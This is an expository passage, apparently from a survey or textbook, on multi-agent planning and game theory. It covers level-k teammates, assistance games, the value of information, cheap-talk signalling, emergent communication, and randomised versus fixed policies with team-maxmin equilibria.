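A level-0 agent ignores the other agent and heads for the nearest 15. Agent 1 moves left, agent 2 moves down, and the team earns 30. A level-1 agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will move down, but it cannot reach that cell in one move, so it still moves left. Agent 2 reasons in the same way. A level-2 agent therefore expects its level-1 partner to act just as a level-0 partner would, and adding more levels does not change the result.

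Caring about the team's total would not help either, because if agent 2 moves down, agent 1 reduces the total from 30 to 25 by moving right. The two agents' reasoning has led them to an equilibrium that is not the best one. Step-by-step reasoning did lead players to the best outcome in Hi-Lo, where the level-0 player chose at random. The result depends on what the level-0 player does, and adding levels of reasoning cannot correct for a poor choice at level 0.

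To fix this, Chandrasekaran and colleagues let some level-0 agents learn by trial and error. The planner gives agent 1 a candidate policy and has agent 2 try different replies, with the team's reward as feedback. If agent 1's policy is to move right, agent 2 will eventually try moving up and discover the reward of 40. The planner then looks for small changes that raise the joint reward further, and starts again from other random policies. It adds the learned policies to the models of agent 2 that agent 1 considers.

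They tested this on three cooperative two-agent problems: a grid meeting task, a box-pushing task in which agents earn most by pushing a large box together, and the shared message channel on which Hansen and colleagues had tested their algorithm. For each problem, they computed the expected reward of agent 1's policy under its beliefs about agent 2, starting from 100 or 200 models. In the third and fourth columns of results, agent 1 weighted the models equally. In the fifth, it gave more weight to models with a higher expected reward.

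| Problem | Steps | Ordinary level 0 | Level 0 that learns | Learning, better models weighted more | Best joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid meeting | 3 | 25.70 | 41.88 | 41.93 | 43.86 |
| Grid meeting | 4 | 21.55 | 37.15 | 53.26 | 58.75 |
| Box pushing | 3 | 4.75 | 73.45 | 76.51 | 85.18 |
| Message channel | 3 | 1.79 | 2.12 | 2.30 | 2.99 |
| Message channel | 4 | 2.80 | 3.13 | 3.17 | 3.89 |
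| Message channel | 5 | 3.29 | 4.08 | 4.16 | 4.79 |

The ordinary agents did worst at box pushing, reaching less than 6% of the optimum. With learning at level 0, the best results were between 77% and 96% of the optimum. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to agent 1's uncertainty about its partner. When agent 1 was certain of the correct model, it found the same policy as the Dec-POMDP solver.

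The repair restores some of a team model's assumptions. The level-0 agent trains with the team's reward, and the planner selects partner policies that might be cooperative. Giving more weight to better models also amounts to expecting a good partner. This weighting helped most in the four-step grid task.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also paired their agent with unfamiliar teammates, who acted at random, repeated a fixed pattern or played optimally. They compared it with OPAT, a planner that assumes optimal teammates, over ten runs of twenty steps each. In box pushing, their agent averaged 36.2 with a random teammate (OPAT averaged 29.3), 54.4 with a patterned one (41.1) and 59.2 with an optimal one (52.1). In the other two problems, it did better than OPAT with random teammates and about as well with optimal ones. It took much longer to compute its actions, mainly because of the learning.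 In a longer study, *Can bounded and self-interested agents be teammates?*, Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues (2017) again concluded that agents with limited nesting may miss the team optimum and that learning at level 0 can help them find it.

### When only one side knows the goal

In the problems so far, agents on a team all know the reward, but a machine that works for a person may not. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this situation as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. Such a model, now often called an assistance game, is a Dec-POMDP in which one agent has private information about the goal.

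Suppose a person is equally likely to want soup or salad. The person first does one chore. Washing the dishes is worth 2, while fetching a pot is worth 1 if the meal is soup and nothing if it is salad. The robot watches and then makes either soup or salad, which is worth 10 if it is what the person wants and nothing otherwise. A person who ignores the robot always washes the dishes, so the robot learns nothing and has to guess. The average total is 2 + 5 = 7.

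They can do better if the person fetches the pot when the meal is soup and washes the dishes when it is salad, because the robot can then tell which to make. The total is 11 for soup and 12 for salad, or 11.5 on average. When the person wants soup, they give up 1 on the chore to gain much more from the robot's help. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) contrasts this with traditional inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's rewards by assuming they act optimally for the task. In an assistance game, the person also has to consider how the robot learns.

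The coordinator argument applies directly. The person and the robot both see the state and each other's actions, so these are common information. The person's only private information is θ, and the robot has none. A prescription for the person gives an action for each possible θ, while a prescription for the robot is just an action. The coordinator knows exactly what the robot knows, so they hold the same belief about θ. The person has seen everything the robot has seen and can compute that belief too. Beliefs about beliefs therefore add no information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a single-agent POMDP.

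The number of prescriptions is again the difficulty. At each step, the coordinator chooses among

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$$

combinations, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible values of θ. With five actions each and ten possible goals, this is 5¹¹, or almost 49 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that exact solvers can then handle only very small games. The paper's method avoids listing the person's prescriptions. Since the person knows θ, a solver can work out the person's best action for each θ separately, given what the robot will do next.

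The original reduction is also optimal only if the person always picks the best action, which requires knowing how the robot will interpret each action. In the kitchen example, a robot that expects the agreed code sees clean dishes and concludes that the person wants salad. If the person always washes the dishes out of habit, the robot will still be certain of this conclusion, even though it is wrong half the time.

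A more cautious robot could keep two models of the person, as an agent in an I-POMDP would. Suppose it thinks the person is equally likely to be using the code or following the habit. After seeing clean dishes, it should put the probability of soup at 1/3. Salad is still its best guess, with an average payoff of 6.7, but asking the person first would be worthwhile if doing so reduced the payoff by less than 3.3.

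## When shared information helps and when it hurts

A robot that asks a person which meal they want can believe the answer, because both have the same reward. An agent with its own goals might mislead the robot, and knowing more may even leave that agent worse off.

### Why a team cannot lose by knowing more

Suppose the members of a team receive extra observations at no cost. Agent *i* used to base its action on $o_i$ and now sees both $o_i$ and something new, $e_i$. For every old policy $\pi_i$ there is a new policy that ignores the addition:

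$$\pi_i'(o_i, e_i) = \pi_i(o_i) \quad \text{for every } e_i.$$

If $\Pi$ is the set of joint policies before the change and $\Pi'$ the set after it, every member of $\Pi$ therefore has a copy in $\Pi'$ with the same value. The best of a larger set is at least as good as the best of a smaller one, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi'} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi).$$

The same argument applies over many steps, with histories in place of single observations. It concerns the best joint policy, which the team may not find. For example, two rescuers with a penalty of −20 do worse if they start following their private signals.

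An information structure specifies what each member of a team observes. In *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, Varaiya (1972) defines its value as the highest expected reward the team can reach with it. A designer would like to maximise this value minus the cost of the observations, but Varaiya thought it more useful to ask when one structure is better than another regardless of the team's reward function.

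In the early 1950s, David Blackwell established when one source of signals is at least as good as another for a single agent in every decision problem. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) explains that this is true exactly when adding noise to the first source's signals, which researchers call garbling, can reproduce the second's.

In a team, the correlation between the members' signals matters as well as their accuracy. Suppose two rescuers each have a signal that is right with probability 0.8, and splitting up now scores 5 because one rescuer at the right door can do part of the job. With independent signals, the best plan is for both to follow them, which scores 6 + 0.32 × 5 = 7.6. With a single shared sensor, the best plan scores 6. When splitting up scores −20, the shared sensor is better. Neither independent signals nor a shared sensor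 is better for every team, even though each rescuer's signal is equally accurate in both cases.

*Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) studies this double role of signals, which give players information about the world and help them correlate their actions. The paper extends Blackwell's comparison of information structures to teams. Part of the result follows from the argument above. If each member can imitate its signal under structure B by adding its own noise to its signal under A, then A is at least as good as B for every team.

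### An agent that is better off ignorant

The proof for teams fails when rewards differ, because the other agents may respond to what an agent knows. An example from Martin Osborne's textbook *An Introduction to Game Theory* has two equally likely states. The row agent chooses T or B, the column agent chooses L, M or R, and the row agent's payoff comes first:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
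| State 1, B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither agent knows the state, L is the column agent's best choice whatever the row agent does. Against T, the column agent expects 0.2 from L and 0.15 from either M or R. Against B, it expects 2 from L and 1.5 from either M or R. The row agent can work out that the column agent will choose L, so it chooses B, and each gets 2.

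Now suppose the column agent learns the state before it chooses, and the row agent knows this. The column agent's best choice is R in state 1 and M in state 2, again whatever the row agent does. B would give the row agent nothing, so it chooses T. The row agent gets 1 and the column agent gets 0.3.

A promise to choose L anyway would not help the column agent. If the row agent believed the promise and chose B, the column agent could get 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. The column agent would give up as much as 1.7 to stay ignorant, provided the row agent could see that it was ignorant.

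If both agents received the sum of the two payoffs, knowing the state would neither help nor hurt them. B with L gives a total of 4 in both states, and no other cell gives more than 3, so they would choose B and L whether or not anyone knew the state.

The column agent also gains if it learns the state in secret. The row agent still expects L and chooses B, so the column agent gets 3 and the row agent gets nothing. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) argues that the usual claim about information being harmful depends on comparing the equilibria of two different games. Neyman instead places both situations inside one larger game and proves that a player cannot be worse off at equilibrium if only that player's information becomes finer.

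A small version of such a larger game shows the difference. Suppose the column agent learns the state with probability *q*, and the row agent knows *q* but not whether the column agent has learned the state. B is worth 2(1 − *q*) to the row agent, so it chooses B if *q* is below 1/2 and T if *q* is above 1/2. If the row agent chooses B, the column agent gets 3 if it knows the state and 2 if it doesn't. If the row agent chooses T, those payoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.2. Knowing the state helps the column agent in both cases. The harm comes entirely from the row agent's belief that the column agent probably knows the state, so learning it can still hurt an agent that cannot hide that it has done so.

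### Everyone can lose

In Osborne's example the row agent loses too, since its payoff falls from 2 to 1. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a simpler case by Bruno Bassan and colleagues. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If they make the same guess, each gets 2, right or wrong. If their guesses differ, the player who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

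When neither player knows the card's colour, player 2 does best to contradict player 1, and each gets 3 on average. If both players see the card first, both name the true colour and each gets only 2.

The effect of seeing the card again depends on whether the other player knows about it. If player 1 sees the card secretly, player 2 still contradicts player 1's guess, and player 1 gets 6. If player 2 knows that player 1 has seen the card, player 2 copies the guess and each gets 2. A team that shared the winnings would ignore the card and make opposite guesses, which guarantees a total of 6.

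*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) gives a condition under which more information helps everyone. A payoff profile lists what each player gets, and it is Pareto optimal if no other possible profile gives one player more without giving another less. If the game with the finer information has only one Pareto optimal profile, then some equilibrium produces that profile, and it gives every player at least as much as any equilibrium with coarser information.

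Teams always meet this condition, because a single number ranks all their outcomes. Some games with unequal rewards also meet it, such as the Stag Hunt, where both hunters get their highest possible payoff when both hunt the stag. The theorem does not guarantee that the players will reach the good equilibrium, and two hunters who distrust each other may still hunt hares.

Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a set of possible payoff profiles has flat sides and corners and more than one Pareto optimal point, then in some game with those possible payoffs, a player prefers an equilibrium under coarser information to every equilibrium under finer information. Finer information does not hurt someone in every such game, but a modeller who knows only which payoffs are possible cannot rule out harm unless one profile is best for everyone.

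Information can raise some players' payoffs and lower others', so Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, compare sources of public information by the outcomes they make possible, regardless of which players prefer them. One source dominates another if, in every game, it can produce the same set of equilibrium outcomes as the other.

### Enemies have no help to withdraw

More information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, even if the enemy knows about it. The proof is almost the same as for a team. Extra observations enlarge player 1's set of policies from $\Pi_1$ to $\Pi_1'$ and leave player 2's set unchanged, so

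$$\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi_1'} \min_{\pi_2} V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The enemy may respond to player 1's knowledge, but the minimum already allows for the worst response. In Osborne's game, the row agent stopped making a choice that had helped the column agent, whereas an enemy was not helping in the first place.

With a penalty of −2 for splitting up, for example, rescuer 1 can expect −1.36 against the enemy if both sides have signals that are right with probability 0.8. If rescuer 1 learns where the victim is, it enters that door. The enemy still does best to do the opposite of its signal, so they meet at the victim's door one time in five, and rescuer 1 expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.4. If the enemy then learns this too, it always enters the empty door, and rescuer 1's expected payoff drops to −2.

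Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a theorem by Pęski that gives the exact conditions under which one information structure is better than another for player 1 in every zero-sum game. If the players' signals err independently, the better structure must give player 1 signals at least as informative, in Blackwell's sense, as those in the other structure, and player 2 signals that are no more informative. Pęski proved the theorem for finite sets of signals and actions, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended it to a large class of infinite ones.

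An agent that acts on private information may reveal it to others. Lehrer and Rosenberg study zero-sum games that two players repeat many times after one of them has received a signal about the payoffs. Each player sees the other's action after every round. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and only the row player knows which one holds. In state 1, the row player wins 1 only when the row player chooses T and the column player chooses L. In state 2, the row player wins 1 only when they choose B and R, respectively.

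In a single round, the row player should choose T in state 1 and B in state 2, which wins half the time. If it does this in every round, the column player soon infers the state and never loses again. Over many rounds, the row player does better by ignoring the state and tossing a coin to choose between T and B, which wins a quarter of the time.

A theorem by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler shows that the informed player cannot do better in the long run. Let $u(p)$ be the value of one round if neither player knows the state and state 1 has probability *p*. The long-run value to a fully informed player is $\text{cav}(u)(p)$, where $\text{cav}(u)$ is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. Here $u(p) = p(1-p)$ is concave, so knowing the state adds nothing to the long-run value of 1/4. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that Blackwell's ranking also holds in these games, so better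 information never harms the player who has it, though it may not help.

### Messages between teammates

A message from a teammate works like a reading from an extra sensor. Teammates have no reason to lie to each other, so a planner only has to decide which messages are worth sending and what each one should mean.

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add explicit messages to the standard team model. In each step, the agents observe, send messages, and then act. Messages arrive instantly and without errors. They change what the receivers believe but not the state of the world, and sending them may reduce the shared reward.

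If sending messages doesn't lower the team's reward, the members can tell each other everything they observe, and planning is no harder than for a single agent. If it does, the planner must compare that loss with the gain from sharing the information. In the rescue problem, telling the partner one signal is worth 0.64 when the penalty is −2 and 6 when the penalty is −20.

Pynadath and Tambe used their model to test rules from earlier research on teamwork. One theory, joint intentions, requires members to make sure at key moments that they all believe the same thing and all know that they do. It ignores the downside of sending messages. A program called STEAM does weigh that downside, but its performance in one application had been found to be less than optimal, which was treated as an anomaly. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to communicate too much in a wide range of problems.

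Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, argues that a firm that collected everything its members know in one place would waste effort on details that don't affect the decision. In one scheme that takes less effort, a central agent announces trial messages, and each member checks its private information and answers yes or no. When everyone says yes, the firm carries out the action assigned to that message. This works if the members are loyal. A self-interested division could reject a plan that suits the firm and wait for one that suits the division better, so members would need an inducement to answer truthfully.

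Even cooperative agents need a shared code to communicate, and they may fail to learn one. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. At the start of training, a speaker's signals are random, so a listener gains nothing by attending to them. As long as the listener ignores the signals, the speaker gains nothing by making them informative.

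Training both agents together does not always solve this. Cope and McBurney give an example in which a speaker sees one of several equally likely facts and a listener must guess which. A correct guess earns the team 1. The speaker can either send a signal or do something else that earns the team *u*. If there are four facts and *u* = 0.6, a team whose speaker never signals averages 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, while a perfect code would earn 1. A partly learned code that works 80% of the time averages only 0.8. A training method that moves only to better policies will therefore not move from silence to this code, even though it might have led to the perfect one.

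One proposal is to have an outside source mix in signals that already carry useful information. The listener then has a reason to respond, and the speaker can earn a reward by copying the signals that produce the right response. In simulations of agents collecting resources, this helped both evolutionary methods and reinforcement learning.

### Cheap talk between agents with different goals

When goals differ, the listener also has to consider whether the speaker would benefit from lying. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on payoffs, commits nobody to an action and cannot be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied how much such messages can convey when the speaker's and listener's interests are partly aligned.

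In the standard example, the state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sender sees it and sends a message, and a receiver then chooses an action *a*. Their rewards are

$$R_{\text{receiver}} = -(a - \theta)^2, \qquad R_{\text{sender}} = -(a - \theta - b)^2.$$

The receiver wants the action to match the state, while the sender wants it to exceed the state by *b*, the bias. For example, an adviser might want a client to invest slightly more than is good for the client.

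The sender cannot report θ exactly at equilibrium. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would report θ + *b* instead of θ. The receiver would then correct for this, and the sender would exaggerate further. But a vague message can be credible, because the sender may be willing to say "low" or "high" truthfully when the only alternative is a large exaggeration.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form. The sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains θ. The receiver chooses the middle of that interval, since all states in it are equally likely. A sender whose state lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If the boundaries are $\theta_0 = 0, \theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, the sender's favourite action at $\theta_n$ must therefore be halfway between the middles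 of the two intervals:

$$\theta_n + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta_{n-1} + \theta_n}{2} + \frac{\theta_n + \theta_{n+1}}{2}\right).$$

Rearranging gives $\theta_{n+1} - \theta_n = \theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Messages about high states are vaguer because the sender is always tempted to exaggerate.

With a bias of 1/20, each interval is longer than the last by 1/5. Three intervals of lengths *x*, *x* + 1/5 and *x* + 2/5 must add up to 1, so *x* = 2/15 and the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15. The receiver responds to the three messages with the actions 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15. At the first boundary, the sender's preferred action is 2/15 + 1/20 = 11/60, which is halfway between 1/15 and 3/10. A fourth interval would not fit, because the increases alone would add up to 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5, which is more than 1.

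In general, *N* messages are possible if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1, the condition that Garrido-Merchán gives. With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two messages are too many, and the sender can convey nothing. The expected losses for a bias of 1/20 are these:

| What the sender reveals | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Which of two intervals | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
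| Which of three intervals | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| The exact state | 0 | 0.0025 |

The sender's loss is always the receiver's loss plus *b*², so both prefer messages that reveal more. Both would do best if the sender could commit to telling the exact truth. Without that commitment, the sender loses about seven times as much as an honest sender would, because the receiver knows that the sender would exaggerate if believed.

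An equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all messages also exists for every bias, including zero. Two agents with identical rewards can therefore fail to communicate, though they also have an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. In a zero-sum game, no equilibrium is better for either player than one with no messages. (Crawford and Sobel's original proof that partitions exist contained some false statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected it, and the theorem stands.)

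The limit of three messages depends on details of the example. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) considers a state that can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 would rather claim 1/4, since the resulting action misses the sender's favourite by 1/16 instead of 3/16. But with a bias below 1/8, even the smallest exaggeration would move the action further from the sender's favourite than the truth would, so the sender can reveal the state exactly.

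A sender can also be believable on some questions and not on others. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy one, but doesn't care which. The buyer would learn nothing from hearing that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If the goods' values and the buyer's alternative are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, naming the better good raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too.

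A receiver with two advisers may be able to deter them from lying by comparing their reports. If some action is bad for both advisers, the receiver can threaten to take it whenever the reports disagree. Neither adviser then gains by lying when the other tells the truth. The advisers will take the threat seriously only if the receiver could have a reason to choose that action.

### Whether learning agents become honest

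The theory describes which messages are stable, but not whether agents will learn to use them. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each item but not how much the other did. The agents took turns, and on each turn an agent could accept the other's latest proposal. If they didn't agree within a randomly chosen limit of four to ten turns, both got nothing.

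Cao and colleagues varied what the agents could tell each other. In some versions each saw the other's proposals, which bound the proposer if the other accepted. In others the agents could send strings of symbols with no fixed meaning, a form of cheap talk. Without a proposal channel, agents still made proposals but could not see what they were accepting. Self-interested agents received the value of their own items, while "prosocial" agents both received the total. The table gives the total reward as a fraction of the highest possible total, averaged over twenty training runs:

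| | No channel | Cheap talk only | Cheap talk and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Cheap talk did not help the self-interested agents. Their messages were mostly one repeated symbol, and they took turns claiming all the items. When they could see proposals, they learned to compromise, and each got more than half of the most it could have had. The prosocial agents used cheap talk to reach almost the highest possible total, although they had come close without any messages.

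The prosocial agents did worse with both channels than with cheap talk alone. Adding a second channel cannot lower the best value a team can reach, so the agents must have failed to learn the best way to use it.

Cao and colleagues conclude that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, and they cite Crawford and Sobel in support. But Crawford and Sobel's theory allows informative messages when the conflict of interest is small enough. The experiment also gave the agents little reason to be honest, because they had no memory of earlier games and could not punish a liar in later ones. Still, the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports that other researchers also found that cheap talk failed among self-interested learners in sequential social dilemmas, games of many steps in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone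 does.

A more recent study, *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), reached a different result with a simpler learner. In this study, a learning algorithm plays the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, with a finite number of equally spaced states. The algorithm estimates the reward for each message in each state. It usually sends messages with high estimates, sometimes sends one at random, and updates the estimate after receiving the reward. The receiver knows the algorithm's current policy and always plays a best response to it. The model might describe a rental platform that advises hosts on prices, if the hosts learn to interpret the advice faster than the algorithm changes.

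With no bias, the algorithm learned to communicate even when its first messages meant nothing. Calvano and colleagues prove that any stable result gives at least 98% of the possible gain from communication in their main setting. Random messages prevent it from reaching the full gain. If the sender reports the truth 90% of the time and otherwise picks a message at random, a receiver who hears 0.9 allows for the chance that the message is random and chooses 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. When the true state is 0.9, the sender would do better to report 0.95, because the receiver would then choose 0.905. The sender thus learns to exaggerate even though it has the same goal as the receiver, and states near the ends of the range come to share a message.

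With a bias, the algorithm never settles. Calvano and colleagues prove that none of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria is stable under this kind of learning. In simulations, the algorithm typically used one message for all states above some threshold. Below it, almost every state had its own message, but the meanings kept shifting because in each state the algorithm learned to use the message for the next state up.

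These unstable messages conveyed more information than the best equilibrium does, and both sides were better off in every simulation. By the time the algorithm had learned to exaggerate, the receiver had adjusted to the new meanings and could still tell the states apart. This result depends on the receiver always knowing what the messages currently mean. A receiver who noticed the changes late would act on old meanings and choose actions that were too high. However, Calvano and colleagues report that Condorelli and Furlan also found substantial communication in simulations where both sender and receiver had to learn.

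## Fixed and randomised plans

A receiver who knows how a sender exaggerates can correct for it, but an enemy who knows an agent's policy can use that knowledge to beat the agent. An agent facing such an enemy may have to act at random to limit the damage, while a team with no enemy never needs to randomise.

### Why a team can do without chance

A policy is fixed if the same history always leads to the same action. Suppose the members of a team randomise instead. An agent that remembers its own history never meets the same history twice in one run. It therefore makes no difference whether it tosses a coin on reaching a history, or tosses coins for all possible histories beforehand and writes down the results. The finished list is a fixed policy. If μ(*d*) is the probability that the agents' lists together make up the fixed joint policy *d*, then

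$$V(\pi) = \sum_d \mu(d)\, V(d) \;\le\; \max_d V(d).$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some fixed joint policy is at least as good as the randomised one. The same holds if the agents use a shared source of randomness, because μ can be any distribution.

With a penalty of −2 for splitting up, for example, the two rescuers average 5.36 if both follow their signals. If rescuer 2 follows its signal nine times in ten and otherwise enters left, the average is 0.9 × 5.36 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.02.

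The result concerns only expected reward. A team with a limit on its average fuel use might do best to choose at random between a fast plan and an economical one. The result also assumes a known model, but agents still learning may need to act randomly to find out what works.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has only one condition on memory, which is that a player never reaches a situation it can't tell apart from an earlier one. An agent that knows how many moves have passed meets this condition, even if it has forgotten much else.

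### Coins in place of memory

An agent with very little memory can fail to meet the condition, and may then gain from randomness. In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) give an example with two agents, two actions and two states that the agents cannot tell apart. In state 1, the agents earn *R* and move to state 2 if both choose A. In state 2, they earn *R* and move back to state 1 if both choose B. Any other pair of actions loses *R* and leaves the state unchanged.

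Suppose the agents remember nothing, not even the time. If both always choose A, they earn *R* once and then lose *R* at every step. Separate fair coins break this loop. Both agents make the right choice one time in four, so the average per step is *R*/4 − 3*R*/4 = −*R*/2. If both can see the same coin, they always match and are right half the time, which averages 0. With *R* = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in state 1, the totals are:

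| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Both always choose A | −8 |
| Separate fair coins | −5 |
| One shared fair coin | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | 10 |

The last policy needs no coin, but each agent has to remember whether it just took action A or B. Bernstein and colleagues prove that extra memory can always replace a shared coin, but do not determine how much memory this takes in general. They also prove that fixed policies with finite memory can come as close to the optimum as desired, even if the process never ends.

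Their planning algorithm uses randomness to save memory. It represents each agent's policy as a finite controller and applies to the controller's nodes the same kind of test that Hansen and colleagues used to delete policy trees. It replaces each deleted node with a random choice among the agent's other nodes. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) instead fixes the number of nodes and optimises all the probabilities at once, including those of the shared coin.

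### Why an enemy changes the answer

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 1 always shows heads and player 2 knows it, player 2 shows tails and player 1 gets −1. Always showing tails is no better. But if player 1 tosses the coin, player 1's average payoff is 0 whatever player 2 does.

A mixture of two bad plans thus has a better guarantee than either. The averaging argument still holds for any one reply by the enemy, but the enemy's reply now depends on the plan:

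$$\min_{\pi_2} \sum_d \mu(d)\, V_1(d, \pi_2) \;\ge\; \sum_d \mu(d)\, \min_{\pi_2} V_1(d, \pi_2).$$

On the right side, the enemy learns which fixed policy *d* player 1 has drawn and replies to it. On the left side, the enemy knows only the probability of each policy and has to choose a single reply. The difference between the two sides is the value of keeping the draw secret, which is 1 in matching pennies.

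A maximin policy may therefore have to be random. The rescuer who faces an enemy with a penalty of −20 also does better by randomising. The best fixed rule guarantees only −13.6, but if the rescuer follows its signal with probability 1/12 and otherwise does the opposite, it averages exactly −12.5 whichever rule the enemy uses.

Randomness is useful only against someone who can adapt. If player 2 is a machine that shows heads 60% of the time, player 1 should always show heads, which wins 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round on average. But a person may be watching the machine and could change its setting.

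### Two teammates and an opponent

A small game combines the two cases. Two teammates and an opponent each pick 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices. The team scores 1 if its members match each other and differ from the opponent, and 0 otherwise. The opponent wants the score to be low.

If the opponent always picks 0 and the team knows this, both members pick 1 and score 1. No random plan could do better.

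Now suppose the opponent knows the team's plan, including any probabilities in it, but does not see how the coins land. A fixed plan guarantees the team only 0, because the opponent copies the members if the plan makes them match, and they score nothing if it doesn't.

Suppose the members toss separate coins, and pick 1 with probabilities *x* and *y*. The team's average score is *xy* if the opponent picks 0 and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) if it picks 1, and the opponent will choose whichever is lower. Multiplying the two scores gives

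$$xy\,(1-x)(1-y) = x(1-x)\cdot y(1-y) \;\le\; \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16},$$

so they cannot both exceed 1/4. Two fair coins make both of them exactly 1/4, which is the best guarantee with separate coins.

If the team members can see a coin toss that the opponent cannot, they can both pick 1 on heads and 0 on tails. They then always match each other and differ from the opponent half the time, which guarantees them an average score of 1/2. No plan guarantees more, because the opponent can choose by tossing a fair coin of its own, and every joint choice by the team then scores 1/2 or less on average.

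When its members flip separate coins, the team loses half its score because they match only half the time. Separate coins make each member's choice unpredictable to its teammate as well as to the opponent.

Without a shared coin, it also matters who has to reveal a plan first. If the opponent has to go first, it does best to announce equal probabilities. Both team members can then pick 1 and average 1/2, twice what they can guarantee when they go first. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, uses an equivalent game with three pennies to show that von Neumann's minimax theorem fails for teams of this kind. With a shared coin, the theorem holds and the value is 1/2 in either order. *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2017) studies how large the gap between the two orders can be.

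### Team-maxmin equilibrium

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the standard solution for a team without a shared coin. The members may agree on their probabilities before play, but each must then draw its own actions independently. If agent *n* is the opponent, they solve

$$\max_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{n-1}} \; \min_{\pi_n} \; V(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n),$$

where *V* is the team's reward. In the game above, the solution is two fair coins, with a value of 1/4.

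Von Stengel and Koller proved that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team than this one, according to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023). Others can be much worse. If all three players pick 1, the team scores 0, but nobody gains by switching alone, because a teammate who switched would break the match and the opponent would give the team a point. Iimura (2024) proves in *On the team-maxmin equilibria* that team-maxmin equilibria also exist in a wide class of games with infinitely many strategies.

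In *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, Celli and Gatti (2017) extended the idea to games of many moves, where it matters when the teammates can communicate. If they can communicate only before play, they can choose a fixed joint policy at random and then follow it. Celli and Gatti call the best such plan a team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device. Farina compares it to a set of sealed envelopes. The teammates put one fixed joint policy in each envelope, choose an envelope at random just before the game, and follow the policy inside. They don't have to meet to choose the envelope, since each can feed the time on a common clock into the same random number generator.

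If the teammates can also communicate privately during play, they can do even better. Suppose the team above has a scout who sees the opponent's choice before the others pick. If the scout can report it, the team scores 1. If not, the team scores 1/2 with a shared coin and 1/4 without one, as it would without a scout.

A single player with perfect recall gains nothing from choosing its whole plan at random in advance, because it can randomise at each move and remember the results. A team does gain from this, because its members do not see the results of each other's randomisation.

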